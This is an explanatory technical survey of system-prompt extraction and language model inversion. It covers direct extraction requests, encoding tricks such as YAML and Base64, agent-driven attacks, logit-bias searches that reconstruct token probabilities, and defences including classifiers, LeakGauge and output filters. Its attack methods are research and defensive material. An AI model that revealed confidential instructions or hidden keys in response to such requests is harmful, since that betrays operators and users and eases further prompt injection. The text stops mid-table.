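# Recovering hidden inserted strings from language model outputs and token probabilities

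## What is a hidden string, and what can an attacker observe?

A language model takes an input and produces an answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. The person who reads the answer has often seen only part of the input. A company that runs a customer-service assistant puts its own instructions before every customer's message. A security tool may add a random key, and a personal assistant may have its owner's medical notes in the input while it drafts a letter to someone else. Each of these is a hidden string, meaning text or tokens in a model's input that somebody wants to keep from the person observing the model.

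A language model computes each token of its answer from its whole input, including the hidden string, so the answer, the token probabilities and sometimes the response time all depend on text the attacker cannot see. The attacker tries to infer the string from these traces. Researchers call reconstructing an input from a model's outputs "language model inversion". How much of the string the attacker can recover depends mainly on which traces are available and whether the string is ordinary language or random characters.

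### From text to probabilities

Before text reaches the model, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its token identifier, a number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses Llama-2, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for its main experiments.

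The same characters can be encoded as different tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3, a family of open models. The server's tokenizer can encode the twelve-character marker that opens a conversational turn as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones, and both versions decode to the same text. An attacker who recovers the characters of a hidden string therefore does not always know which tokens the model received.

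The server joins the operator's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents into what Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, describe as one flat sequence of identifiers, in which a few reserved ones mark where one part ends and the next begins. At every position in that sequence the model computes a hidden state, a vector that depends on the token at that position and on all the tokens before it. To score candidates for the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row for each vocabulary token:

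$$z = W h$$

The entry $z_i$ is the logit, or raw score, of token $i$. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to about 87%.

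The logarithm of $p_i$ is the token's logprob. At temperature 1 it equals $z_i$ minus a number that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits. Some interfaces let the user set a logit bias, which adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax.

The system then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation. At temperature zero, it always takes the highest-scoring token instead. Operators can also limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Under any of these settings, the reader sees only the chosen token at each step, not the probabilities the model computed for all 32,000 tokens.

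### Kinds of hidden string

The most familiar kind of hidden string is the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the user's messages. The operator hides it from users, and from competitors who might pose as users, because system prompts often contain the proprietary part of an application (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*).

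Random keys work more like passwords. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to answer restricted questions, medical ones in one of its two tests, only when a key of ten random tokens precedes the query. Only authorised users hold the key. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider keeps the key from its own customers, who upload data to train a model further and can strip out its safety training by doing so. The provider adds a few safety examples that begin with 150 random tokens to the customer's data, and later puts the same tokens in front of every request to restore the safe behaviour. Known-answer detection, which tests a document for malicious instructions, also uses a secret key. *DataSentinel* (2025) asks a model to repeat a random seven-character key while ignoring the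 document, and treats the key's absence from the output as a sign of tampering. The defender has to keep that key from whoever wrote the document.

Separators mark where untrusted text begins and ends in a prompt. An attacker who could predict the closing separator could write it into a message and make the rest of the message look like the operator's words. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) therefore varies the separators around the user's input; one example pair is the words BEGIN and END between rows of zeros. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) generates a new separator for each request. For structured data, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests a similar defence that attaches six random characters to field names.

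A canary is a unique string that an operator adds to a prompt and that should never appear in an answer. If it does appear, the prompt has probably leaked. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* shows how to insert one with Rebuff, a security tool. An attacker would want to recover a canary only to avoid detection, since a user who knew the string could ask the model to leave it out.

Reserved special tokens may not belong on this list. They are vocabulary entries with assigned functions, such as marking the start of a document or separating turns in a dialogue (*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, 2025). Many vocabularies also contain untrained special tokens, which developers include for purposes such as fine-tuning a model later without changing its tokenizer (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024). An unused reserved token cannot serve as a secret marker in an open-weight model, one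 whose parameters anyone can download, because the vocabulary comes with the download. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every control token. Anthropic and Google have not released the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) could obtain only token counts from them. Their special tokens are unpublished but easier to guess than random strings, because developers tend to name such tokens in similar ways.

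The hidden strings that most concern ordinary people are their private data. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) lists calendars, credentials, health records and financial data among the things an assistant needs in its input. The assistant then sends emails and messages to third parties, from whom the user wants to keep that data. Users may also want to hide their prompts from the machines that process them. Ye and colleagues describe distributed inference, in which several participants each run a few layers of one model. Later participants receive intermediate hidden states or the final output, but never the user's prompt.

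### Natural-language and random secrets

For an attacker, the most important difference between these strings is whether knowledge of language helps to guess them. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens because a user might guess a meaningful secret such as "You are a helpful assistant." That sentence has 28 characters, but anyone who has seen a few system prompts would try it early.

Partial recoveries are also easier to complete when the hidden string is natural language. An attacker who knows the topic of a prompt and half of its words can often fill in the rest, because few continuations make sense. One of the prompts that Morris and colleagues recovered without error asks about the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation, and almost every word in it can be guessed from the others. They were less successful with names. A question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship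 came back as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program", which kept the form of the question but replaced the arbitrary name with a plausible invented one.

A random string is arbitrary all the way through. If a defender picks seven capital letters independently and uniformly, there are

$$26^7 = 8{,}031{,}810{,}176$$

possibilities, about 8 billion. Secrets of this sort are easier to compare in bits, where $n$ bits stand for $2^n$ equally likely values. Since $\log_2 26^7 \approx 32.9$, the seven letters amount to about 33 bits. An attacker who has somehow learned the first six letters still faces 26 equally likely candidates for the seventh. No grammar or common sense narrows them down, and so every letter has to come out of the model's behaviour or out of luck.

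| Random secret | Equally likely values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 8 digits | 100 million | 26.6 |
| 7 capital letters | about 8 billion | 32.9 |
| 7 characters from capitals, small letters and digits | about 3.5 trillion | 41.7 |
| 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 | about $10^{45}$ | 150 |
| 150 tokens from the same vocabulary | about $10^{676}$ | 2,245 |

(The last two rows slightly overstate the number of distinct texts, because different token sequences can decode to the same characters.)

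An attacker's uncertainty about a hidden string, measured in bits, depends on the number of possible strings rather than their length. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* produced 84 refined separators, many of them long. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* notes that this pool is in a public repository, and an attacker who has it faces only 84 possibilities, or 6.4 bits. A single reserved token drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives at most 15 bits. A one-word secret, like those in the prompts of *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), is in the same range or lower, because people do not pick words uniformly from the dictionary.

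Many real secrets have both predictable and unpredictable parts. A phone number has unpredictable digits in a known format, and a system prompt in fluent English may contain a random password. The attacker can fill in the predictable part from knowledge of language but has to extract the rest.

### What the attacker sees

The weakest common attacker sees only written answers. Fairoze and colleagues define this access as sampled text without logits, token probabilities or internal states, which is what a user of a chat website has. The attacker can still observe an answer's length, formatting and choice of examples as well as its literal meaning, and all of these may vary with the hidden string. But a short answer can carry only limited information. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 have about 1.02 billion possible combinations, fewer than the 8 billion values of the seven-letter key,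 so no method could always recover that key from two tokens of text.

Some programming interfaces also return the logprobs of the few most likely tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a well-known service that exposed the top five. The attacker then has exact values for those tokens but none for the tens of thousands of others. With all the logprobs, the attacker has the complete distribution at each position, which for Llama-2 means 32,000 numbers. A logit bias setting gives an attacker more information than the written answers but less than the full distribution, since it lets a user change the scores and see whether the chosen token changes.

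An attacker can also use response times as evidence, usually the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. This delay can depend on what other people have sent, because servers often keep a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that they reuse when a later input begins in the same way. An attacker may be able to measure delays without logprobs, and one who is monitoring the network may be able to do so without being able to read the answer.

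Hidden states are the strongest view, and usually only a party that runs some of the computation has them, such as a participant in the distributed systems that Ye and colleagues describe. Except for response times, the weaker views can be computed from the stronger ones. Anyone with the last hidden state and the matrix $W$ can compute all the logits, apply the softmax to get all the logprobs, and use those to pick out the top five or sample a token. So for the same queries, the best attack on a stronger view is at least as good as the best attack on a weaker one, and a defence that fails against an attacker who sees only written answers will also fail if the interface returns more.

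An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from what they can observe about the secret. Morris and colleagues assume no access to the model's weights. Ye and colleagues assume full access, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their weights and also run a public web service, but their attacker still sees only text from the deployment that holds the prompt. Fairoze and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't need the weights but can query the same public model before targeting a victim. By putting secrets of their own choosing in the model's input, the attacker can learn how its answers change with the secret.

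Attackers also differ in whether they choose the queries. A passive observer sees only the model's answers to other people's requests, and may see just one. The last participant in a distributed system is in this position. A user of a web service can choose queries, send many of them to the same hidden system prompt, and base each new one on the earlier answers. This is a large advantage because some answers may depend on the secret much more than others. Fairoze and colleagues use "passive" and "active" differently, for two kinds of adversary who both choose queries. Their passive adversary uses ordinary-looking prompts, while their active adversary writes prompts that make the model encode the secret in its output.

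Some attackers control part of the input and see little of the output. In Zhan and colleagues' setting, the attacker controls only the text of one tool result, such as a web page that an assistant retrieves. A separator is fairly easy to keep secret from such an attacker, as long as no answer containing it reaches them.

### Measuring a recovery

Researchers score recovered text in several ways, and the same attempt can get very different scores. For example, one prompt in the test set of Morris and colleagues was "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?" Their method returned "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?"

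Exact match is the share of hidden strings recovered without a single error, and this attempt contributes zero to it.

Token F1 measures overlap regardless of order. Counting whole words for simplicity and leaving out the question mark, the true prompt has 9 words, the recovered one has 11, and they share 8. Precision, the share of recovered words that are right, is $P = 8/11$. Recall, the share of true words that the attacker found, is $R = 8/9$. F1 combines the two:

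$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 8}{11 + 9} = 0.80$$

or 80 on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

BLEU, a score that researchers first developed for machine translation, also rewards the right order. It takes the share of single words in the recovered text that also occur in the original, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and forms the geometric mean. Here the shares are 8/11, 6/10, 4/9 and 3/8:

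$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{8}{11} \times \tfrac{6}{10} \times \tfrac{4}{9} \times \tfrac{3}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.52$$

A recovered text shorter than the original would incur a penalty, but that does not apply here. Published scores count tokens, so they can differ slightly from scores that count words.

An F1 of 80 would mostly satisfy someone who wanted the gist of the prompt, even though the one word that set this tournament apart from others is missing. For a password, the same score is close to worthless if only the complete string works. Fairoze and colleagues therefore use other measures for random digits. They report the share of digits recovered correctly, where blind guessing gets 10%, and the share of complete secrets recovered, where guessing gets one in $10^N$ for $N$ digits. They also estimate how many bits of uncertainty the attacker has left. With no leak, this is about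 3.32 bits per digit, or 13.3 for four digits, and it falls to zero when the attacker can name the secret with certainty. An attack that leaves 3 of the 13.3 bits may rarely guess the whole secret on its first try, but it has cut ten thousand candidates to roughly eight.

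## Can the model simply be made to repeat the hidden text?

The simplest way to learn a hidden string is to ask the model for it. In experiments from 2023 to 2026, this often recovered at least the gist of a system prompt, and sometimes every word. Direct extraction is therefore the baseline for indirect attacks, which infer the prompt from probabilities or response times. Indirect attacks are worthwhile only when asking fails, or when it returns a paraphrase and the attacker needs the exact text.

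Two public contests in 2023, HackAPrompt and the online game Tensor Trust, collected thousands of players' attacks on protected prompts. A short message could defeat protective instructions on the models of the time, all now obsolete.

### Why a model can copy its own input

A model must be able to read its system prompt to follow it. It must also be able to copy text, because users ask it to quote contracts, correct essays and translate letters they have pasted in. It copies one token at a time. Once the answer contains the first few words of a passage, the next word becomes very probable, and each correct word makes the following one easier to predict.

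This computation can copy the operator's instructions as well as the user's text, because both are in the same sequence of tokens. Whether the model keeps the system prompt confidential depends on its training, in which it learned to comply with most requests and refuse some. A request for the system prompt can resemble either kind.

A model can copy a random key about as easily as an English sentence, which matters for defences that rely on such a key. A paraphrase is much more likely to lose the key than the sentence, though, because a random key has no meaning for the paraphrase to preserve.

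### Ways of asking

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often plain requests recover hidden prompts. They wrote five short queries, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and tried them on 11 models with prompts from three collections. The attacker saw only written answers, and every query started a fresh conversation. An extraction counted as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, possibly with other text in between. By this measure, the attack recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B. It recovered every sentence word for word for 43% to 74% of prompts, depending on the model. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat both mark where the system prompt ends, but these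 markers alone did not prevent extraction. However, the prompts in this test contained no instruction to keep them secret.

When a model refuses a plain request, the attacker can ask for the same text in another form, such as a configuration file, a foreign language or a cipher. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) took 46 system prompts that their models had not revealed when asked directly and requested each one in a range of formats. Requests for YAML, a readable format for configuration files, revealed 50% to 96% of the prompts, depending on the model. Requests for Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits, revealed 4% to 26%, and requests for Morse code revealed 0% to 20%.

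Sahu and colleagues suggest that models treat the YAML request as a harmless formatting job. The pattern fits that explanation, since YAML changes only how the request looks, not its words. Their leak rates overstate how often an attacker would recover the whole prompt, because a judge model counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak. The percentages for three of the seven models also correspond to sets of 29 to 34 prompts rather than 46.

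Some attackers let a program search for a good query. One such method, PLeak, optimises queries on a model the attacker controls and then sends them to the target. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, compared it with Raccoon, a catalogue of handwritten templates, on a known prompt of 1,168 tokens. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and scored each extraction by the cosine similarity between its vector $a$ and the true prompt's vector $b$:

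$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With three attempts per target, PLeak scored 0.766 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.454 on GPT-4o, while the handwritten templates scored 0.950 and 0.701.

Zheng and colleagues also built an attack of their own, JustAsk, in which an AI agent chooses the queries. The agent has 14 techniques that fit in a single message, such as role-play, and 14 patterns that spread a request over several, for example by starting with a trivial question and building up. It ranks each technique $s$ by

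$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the technique's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it and $N$ is the number of attempts overall. The second term is large for techniques with few tries, so the agent does not settle too early on one that happened to work.

JustAsk improved only modestly on plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made a plain request scored about 0.80 with either three or ten attempts, while JustAsk scored 0.756 with three and 0.889 with ten. Its advantage was consistency across target models. On the 1,168-token prompt, it scored 0.752 on DeepSeek V3, lower than the handwritten templates, and 0.727 on GPT-4o, slightly higher than the templates.

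### Telling an extraction from an invention

A model asked for its instructions may output invented ones, and a real attacker has no true prompt to check them against. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito reasoned that copies of the real prompt should match across attempts more closely than inventions do. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions of known prompts to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, given other extractions from the same target. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest estimate. When that estimate was above 90%, the extraction was genuine more than nine times in ten for every model in their main comparison except Alpaca-7B, for which it was genuine about 80% of the time.

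They used agreement between languages in the same way, asking several commercial services for their prompts in languages other than English and translating the answers back. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers matched a published version of its prompt, except that three sentences were missing and one was new. They think it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, since the differences were the same in every language.

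Agreement between attempts is especially good evidence for a random string. If a model returns the same seven random letters in several separate conversations, it is probably copying them, although models do produce some "random" strings more often than others. Agreement is weaker evidence for ordinary prose, because attempts on the same model are not independent. If training has left a model with a stable but false description of itself, it will give that description every time.

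This problem affects the largest extraction study so far. In January 2026 Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 commercial models, of which 12 were closed, 23 were open-weight and 6 were community variants of open models. The agent had up to 20 attempts per model. The researchers measured the similarity between repeated attempts with the same technique and between attempts with different techniques, and averaged the two. They counted an average of at least 0.7 as success, and all 41 models passed. 33 of them needed only a single request to reflect on their own guidelines. A stricter threshold reduces the count quickly:

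| Required agreement | Models that pass, of 41 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 (100%) |
| 0.75 | 37 (90.2%) |
| 0.80 | 30 (73.2%) |
| 0.85 | 19 (46.3%) |

The content of the extractions is a bigger concern than the threshold. Only one, from Grok, was verbatim (2%). Another 29% gave detailed rules in paraphrase, and 68% gave little more than a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Almost any assistant would consistently describe itself that way, with or without a system prompt. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' interfaces, and some of the models may have had no operator's prompt to reveal. Eleven models also named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one, whichever technique the agent used, so repeated attempts can evidently agree on something false.

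Zheng and colleagues could check a few extractions against known text. Their version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one that its developer, xAI, had published. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the similarity to text from the decompiled software was 0.94. The prompts of two other programming assistants, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, are in public source code, and JustAsk scored 0.87 and 0.67 on them. JustAsk can clearly recover the substance of a real prompt. But Grok appears to be designed for disclosure, and Claude Code revealed its prompt on the first request, so these successes are weak evidence about the harder targets. Zheng and colleagues also note that when there is no public prompt to compare with, their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

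### Long prompts and hidden outputs

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy. An agent's system prompt can contain thousands of tokens of tool descriptions, procedures and safety rules, and the user may see only a final answer or a series of clicks. They ran an existing attack on 150 prompts in five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts became more complex. It also did worse when a script deleted the model's reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer.

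Their own attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of the parts that system prompts usually have and reconstructs them one at a time. After each answer, one language model updates the reconstruction and describes what still seems to be missing, and a second writes the next query to get it. The program stops when new answers add few new words. If the answers keep adding text but the description of what is missing stays the same, the program treats the new text as probably invented and restarts from a different angle.

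Li and colleagues also criticise the usual scores. In their example, the true prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks gets a BLEU score of 59 out of 100, because nearly all the words are the same. A correct version with different wording and layout gets 2.5. They therefore use a language model to list the prompt's structural keywords, such as its identity, technical terms and constraints, and they report the share that the attacker recovers.

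ExtraHerO recovered an average of 31% of these keywords from GPT-4o used as a chatbot, compared with 20% for the best of five earlier attacks. Its BLEU score was lower, at 5 against 11. The researchers then tested six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. They placed the query as visible text on a web page, and the agent read it from the screen and typed its reply. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords, depending on the agent. The earlier attacks recovered no keywords in 24 of the 30 combinations of attack and agent.

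Similarity of meaning, which Li and colleagues prefer to word overlap, is also flawed because failed extractions can score highly. One failed extraction in their examples contained only an empty answer form and a statement that the model lacked the information. It scored 83 out of 100, while a nearly complete reconstruction of the same prompt scored 85. On the six agents, the simplest attack recovered no keywords but still scored between 53 and 63. Zheng and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.6 in their results need not mean the attacker has learned anything specific.

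Attackers may want a system prompt because it helps them plan another attack. Li and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. Including the extracted prompt in the injected text raised the success rate on the chatbot from 13% to 77%. I would be cautious about the size of this effect because the wording of the injected instruction also changed. Even an extraction attack that had recovered almost none of the keywords raised the rate to 41%.

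### Defences and the attacks they answer

A defender can add protective text to the prompt, screen the user's query or filter the answer. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LeakGauge, which screens queries in a new way, by reading token probabilities before the model answers. The table lists each defence with the attack it is meant to stop.

| Defence | Attack it answers | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
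|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | Plain requests | None |
| Descriptions of known attacks, added to the prompt | The techniques it describes | None |
| Explicit rules against partial or reconstructable disclosure | Changes of encoding | None |
| Classifier that reads the query | Requests that resemble known attacks | None in the comparison below |
| LeakGauge | Extraction requests in unfamiliar wording | A separate stress test |
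| Output filter | Word-for-word repetition | Yes, and it failed on capable models |

Zheng and colleagues tested protective text on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using prompts they knew. Without a defence, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though the score rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A longer text that described the known attack techniques and how to respond to them lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587. This second test favoured the defender, who knew the attacks, while the attacker knew nothing of the defence.

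Those figures may understate what protective text can do. When Li and colleagues added a similar plain instruction, ExtraHerO's similarity score fell only from 81 to 73, but its share of recovered keywords fell from 50% to 15%, so the attacker still got the gist but lost most of the details. Li and colleagues point out that they had not designed any of the attacks to get around a defence, so an attacker who tried to would probably do better.

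To defend against attacks that change the encoding, Sahu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt's confidentiality clause as a list of explicit rules. The rules forbid revealing part of the secret or anything that would let a reader reconstruct it, and they take priority over all other requests. The success rate of YAML attacks fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini. On Llama-3-8B, attacks using three of the four character-level encodings worked slightly better after the change. Sahu and colleagues argue that random separators don't prevent these attacks, because the complete prompt is still there for the model to reformat.

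Query classifiers screen the user's message without using the model that holds the hidden text. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested two of them, PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard, on a collection of extraction attacks that neither had been trained on, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless queries, the released version of PromptGuard-2 detected 33% of attacks and that of PIGuard detected 67%. After further training on a different collection of extraction attacks, they detected 85% and 87%, respectively.

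LeakGauge caught 96% under the same conditions. It places a fixed sentence after the user's query, in which the model announces that it will now give its system prompt. The model does not generate this sentence. The defender only reads how probable the model finds each of its tokens $z_t$, given the whole input $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$\ell_t = \log P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The announcement is a more natural continuation of an extraction request than of an ordinary question. A neural network with fewer than 500 parameters turns the list of logprobs into a risk score. The check added about 10 milliseconds per request, because the server can reuse the KV cache for the input.

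An alternative is to measure how likely the model is to continue with the opening words of the secret prompt itself. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found this less reliable than using the announcement. They trained both versions on English prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on Japanese prompts. They report the chance that a random attack gets a higher risk score than a random harmless query, where 0.5 is guesswork. That chance fell from 0.92 to 0.65 for the version using the secret's opening words and stayed at about 0.98 for the version using the announcement. Across 11 models, the announcement version reached at least 0.94 when both the attacks and the protected texts were new to the detector.

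A 5% false-alarm rate would still be a burden in practice. If 10 of 10,000 requests were attacks, LeakGauge would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 500 harmless requests, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be real. The main results, including the 96% figure, assume an attacker who does not know how the detector works. Zhang, Dong and colleagues separately stress-tested it against an attacker who had full access to the detector and used an automated search for text that would lower its score.

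An output filter checks the answer for the secret. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested one that returns nothing if the answer and the prompt share any run of five words or word pieces. It stopped their basic attack completely on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one other model. They then adapted the attack by asking the model to put a symbol between the words, which the attacker removes afterwards, or to encrypt the text with a simple cipher. Alpaca-7B could not follow these instructions, so the filter still worked. The adapted attack recovered 35% of prompts on average from Vicuna-33B, and between 68% and 80% from Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the collection of prompts. Nearly all of these successes came from the added symbols, since none of the three models could apply the cipher. Newer models are far better at following such instructions, so the filter should protect them less. It would also miss a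 secret that the model refuses to repeat but that influences the rest of the answer.

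## How are token probabilities obtained when the interface withholds them?

A model that refuses to repeat its system prompt still uses that prompt to compute the probability of every possible next token. An attacker who has all of those probabilities can try to work backwards to the prompt. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial interface that returned scores for the whole vocabulary. Many interfaces did accept a logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of a chosen token. An attacker can work out the missing values by observing how this bias changes the model's choices.

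Morris and colleagues reconstruct prompts with an inverter, a second model trained to turn probabilities back into text. It works well only with nearly the whole distribution, so the attacker needs the probabilities of unlikely tokens as well as likely ones. Sampling many answers and counting the tokens is a poor way to estimate these probabilities. A token with a probability of 4.5 in 100,000 turns up about once in 22,000 samples, and an attacker would need about 2.2 million samples to see it 100 times, which is enough to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. Most tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary must be rarer than that.

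### Searching with a logit bias

Suppose the interface returns only the chosen token. The attacker sets the temperature to zero and sends the same request repeatedly with different biases on one token $i$. That token becomes the answer once the bias exceeds the gap between its logit and the top token's:

$$g_i = z_{\text{top}} - z_i$$

Morris and colleagues find this smallest sufficient bias by binary search. They double the bias until token $i$ wins, then repeatedly halve the interval that must contain the gap. If the gap is 9.7, biases of 1, 2, 4 and 8 fail and 16 succeeds. The attacker can then try 12 and 10, which succeed, and 9.5, which fails, so the gap lies between 9.5 and 10. After doing this for every token, the attacker can compute all the probabilities at temperature 1:

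$$p_i = \frac{e^{-g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} e^{-g_j}}$$

If the gaps can be as large as $B$ and the attacker wants each one to within $\epsilon$, the search takes about

$$N = |V| \, \log_2 \frac{B}{\epsilon}$$

requests. The search for one token does not depend on the results for any other, so the attacker can run them all in parallel.

Carlini and colleagues found a faster method, which biases many tokens in the same request. The attacker then learns which of them scored highest with the biases added, and this is more informative than a yes or no about a single token. Their best version needed 3.7 requests per token, compared with 10 for the one-at-a-time search, and was more precise. By their analysis, any method would need at least about half as many requests as this version.

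### Undoing the bias on a visible logprob

An interface that returns the top five logprobs after applying the bias makes the attacker's job much easier. A large enough bias pushes any token into the visible list, where the attacker can read its logprob in one request and then correct for the bias. The correction, which Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) give in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, follows from the token's odds, the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. At temperature 1 these are

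$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding a bias $b$ to token $i$ multiplies the top of the right-hand fraction by $e^b$ and leaves the bottom as it was. The odds therefore grow by exactly that factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{1-p_{\text{biased}}} = e^{b} \, \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}}$$

Solving for the true probability gives

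$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{e^{b}(1-p_{\text{biased}}) + p_{\text{biased}}}$$

For example, suppose a bias of 10 raises a token's probability to 0.5. Then

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{0.5}{e^{10} \times 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{e^{10}+1} \approx 0.0000454$$

or about 4.5 in 100,000.

The bias must be large enough to bring the token into the visible list, but not so large that the token's biased probability rounds to 1. With a bias of 100, the biased probability of the token in the example would differ from 1 by only about $10^{-39}$. An ordinary computer would round it to exactly 1, and the original probability could not be recovered. Hayase and colleagues usually had a rough estimate $\hat{p}$ of the probability from an earlier query. They set the bias to $-\log \hat{p}$, which brings the biased odds close to even, and this first choice worked more than 99% of the time. An attacker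 collecting a whole vocabulary for the first time has no such estimate for most tokens.

A second method avoids the problem by measuring each token against a reference, normally the top token $R$. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens, which leaves $R$ in fifth place and still visible. The difference between two logprobs $y$ equals the difference between the biased logits, so the attacker only has to subtract the bias:

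$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each request therefore gives four relative logits, and no step involves a probability very close to 1.

Even a far more restrictive interface can leak the distribution. Carlini and colleagues consider one that shows only the top token's logprob and allows no bias other than −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 frees a little probability, which the softmax shares out among the other tokens, so the top token's logprob rises by a small amount $\Delta$. The unlikely token's original probability is

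$$p_i = \frac{1-e^{-\Delta}}{1-e^{-1}}$$

For the token in the example above, $\Delta$ is only about 0.00003, so a little noise in the returned values would spoil the estimate.

### What a full set of probabilities costs

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates how many API calls it takes to obtain the token probabilities at a single position. For a service like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the estimate is 800,000 calls if the API returns no logprobs and 20,000 if it returns the top five logprobs.

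The 20,000 is 100,000 divided by 5. The 800,000 comes from the search formula with $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, and it matches a base-10 logarithm, since $\log_{10} 10^8 = 8$. The logarithm should be base 2, because each step of a binary search halves the interval. Eight halvings would narrow a range of 100 only to about 0.4. Using base 2 gives 27 steps per token and about 2.7 million calls.

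An attacker would probably not need 27 steps, because real services are too noisy for that much precision to be useful. When Hayase and colleagues scored the same eight-token text 1,000 times on an OpenAI model, the total logprob had a standard deviation of 0.068. The figure of 20,000 calls is too low in practice. It assumes five new tokens per call with no reference token, a method Finlayson and colleagues found numerically unstable. Their stable version uses a reference token and takes 25,000 calls.

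OpenAI's interface gave slightly different probabilities for identical requests, as if it were switching at random among several copies of the model. The attacker can leave two top tokens unbiased and use the difference between their logprobs to identify which copy gave each answer. With four copies, the estimated number of calls rises to 133,000.

Carlini and colleagues measured how the methods perform. The fourth column of the table scales their results to 100,000 tokens.

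| The attacker sees | Method | Requests per token | Requests for 100,000 tokens | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
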